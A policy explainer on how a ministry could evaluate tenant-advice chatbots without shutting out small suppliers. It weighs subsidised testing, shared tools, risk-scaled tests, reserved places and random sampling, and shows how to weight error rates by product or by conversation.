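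A bad result can also ruin a small firm that has one or two large customers. If the result is accurate, tenants may be better off if the firm loses those sales, but a bad result that arises by chance is unfair to the firm. Suppose Tenbury's chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time and the ministry asks it 20 questions. It has about a 7.5 per cent chance of getting at least three wrong, which would look like a failure rate of 15 per cent or more. Larger tests and published margins of error reduce this risk.

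A practice round also helps. In NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), developers submitted one algorithm, received a report card and could then submit up to two more before NIST's planned public report. A low rank doesn't always drive a developer away. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* describes an Entrust algorithm that ranked 178th, up from its predecessor's 289th. But Entrust is a large security company and can survive a poor result more easily than Tenbury could.

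### Offering tests or requiring them

Small firms' lack of testers is a reason to offer them optional help. The loss of safeguards after fine-tuning is a reason to go further with products that could do serious harm, and require companies to have the adapted version tested before people use it. Companies could use private testers, so the government would not have to run every test.

Requiring evaluation brings in firms that would never volunteer, but a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A £20,000 test equals 2 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of £1 million, and 0.002 per cent for one with sales of £1 billion. Some small firms with good products might leave the market, and their customers would have fewer suppliers.

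Buyers can also make a voluntary test compulsory in practice. Developers submit face recognition algorithms to NIST voluntarily, as the Security Industry Association points out, but a vendor that declines can't compete for contracts that require a NIST result. If public bodies set a similar requirement in chatbot contracts, they should first make sure that small firms can get their models tested in time to bid.

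### Five ways to widen entry

| Method | Main cost | Distortion it reduces | Distortion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidised testing | Skilled time for each product | Good small firms stay out because of cost | Firms with weak products can still decline |
| Shared tools | Writing and replacing test questions | Small firms can't afford to prepare | Firms that test themselves may publish only good scores |
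| Tests scaled to risk | Sorting products by risk, with some mistakes | A long test keeps simple products out | Results for low-risk products are less precise |
| Reserved places | Fewer places for other applicants | Well-known firms fill a selective programme | Only firms that apply can enter |
| Random sampling of products in use | Subscriptions, testers and legal work | Firms refuse, or enter a special version | Chance error, and products that testers can't reach |

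A subsidy should cover the company's own time as well as the testers', since ARIA was free and still attracted few entrants. At an invented rate of £100 an hour, a 75-hour test, which is within the usual range in Singapore's pilot, would cost £7,500. Testing one product from each of the thirty-one eligible companies that declined the ministry's invitation would cost about £230,000. The effect on entry could be large. In the earlier example of entry costs, reducing a small developer's cost from 40 points to 15 would raise the share that enters from 20 to 70 per cent.

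Shared tools cost more at the start but less for each additional company. NIST gives every face recognition developer the same programming interface and a package that checks whether the software behaves the same on the developer's computers as on NIST's. The ministry could likewise publish a standard way to connect chatbots and 200 practice questions, and keep the scored questions secret. It would have to replace the questions when the law changed or companies learned them.

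Tests can be much shorter for systems that pose less risk. If a system gets 1 per cent of answers wrong, a test needs 299 independent questions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error. It needs about 3,000 questions if the error rate is 0.1 per cent, but only 59 if the rate is 5 per cent, and this shorter test may be enough for a chatbot that only gives office opening hours. Sorting systems by risk is difficult, however, because a chatbot that the company describes as an opening-hours service may also answer questions about eviction.

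Reserving places is useful only when there are more applicants than places, as when the British medical regulator chose seven products from 51 applications. If the ministry had ten places, it could keep four for companies with fewer than fifty employees, though this would achieve little if only two such companies applied. The share of small firms in the trial would then reflect the quota, so the ministry would have to weight the results before drawing conclusions about the market.

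Random sampling is the only one of the five options that doesn't depend on companies volunteering. The ministry would list all sixty chatbots, draw some at random and test the versions that tenants use. It would need access, and because a supplier's terms of use could forbid testing, it might have to ask housing associations for permission or obtain legal powers.

The ministry would also have to decide whether to average results across products or across conversations. Suppose six large suppliers handle 80 per cent of tenants' conversations and give a wrong answer in 4 per cent of theirs, while the other 54 handle 20 per cent and give a wrong answer in 12 per cent of theirs. The average product is then wrong in (6 × 4 + 54 × 12) ÷ 60 = 11.2 per cent of its conversations, but only 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 per cent of all conversations contain a wrong answer. A housing association choosing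 among unfamiliar suppliers would learn more from the first figure, while a minister who wanted to know how often chatbots mislead tenants would need the second. The ministry could estimate both by testing all six large suppliers' chatbots and a random twelve of the others, then weighting the results.
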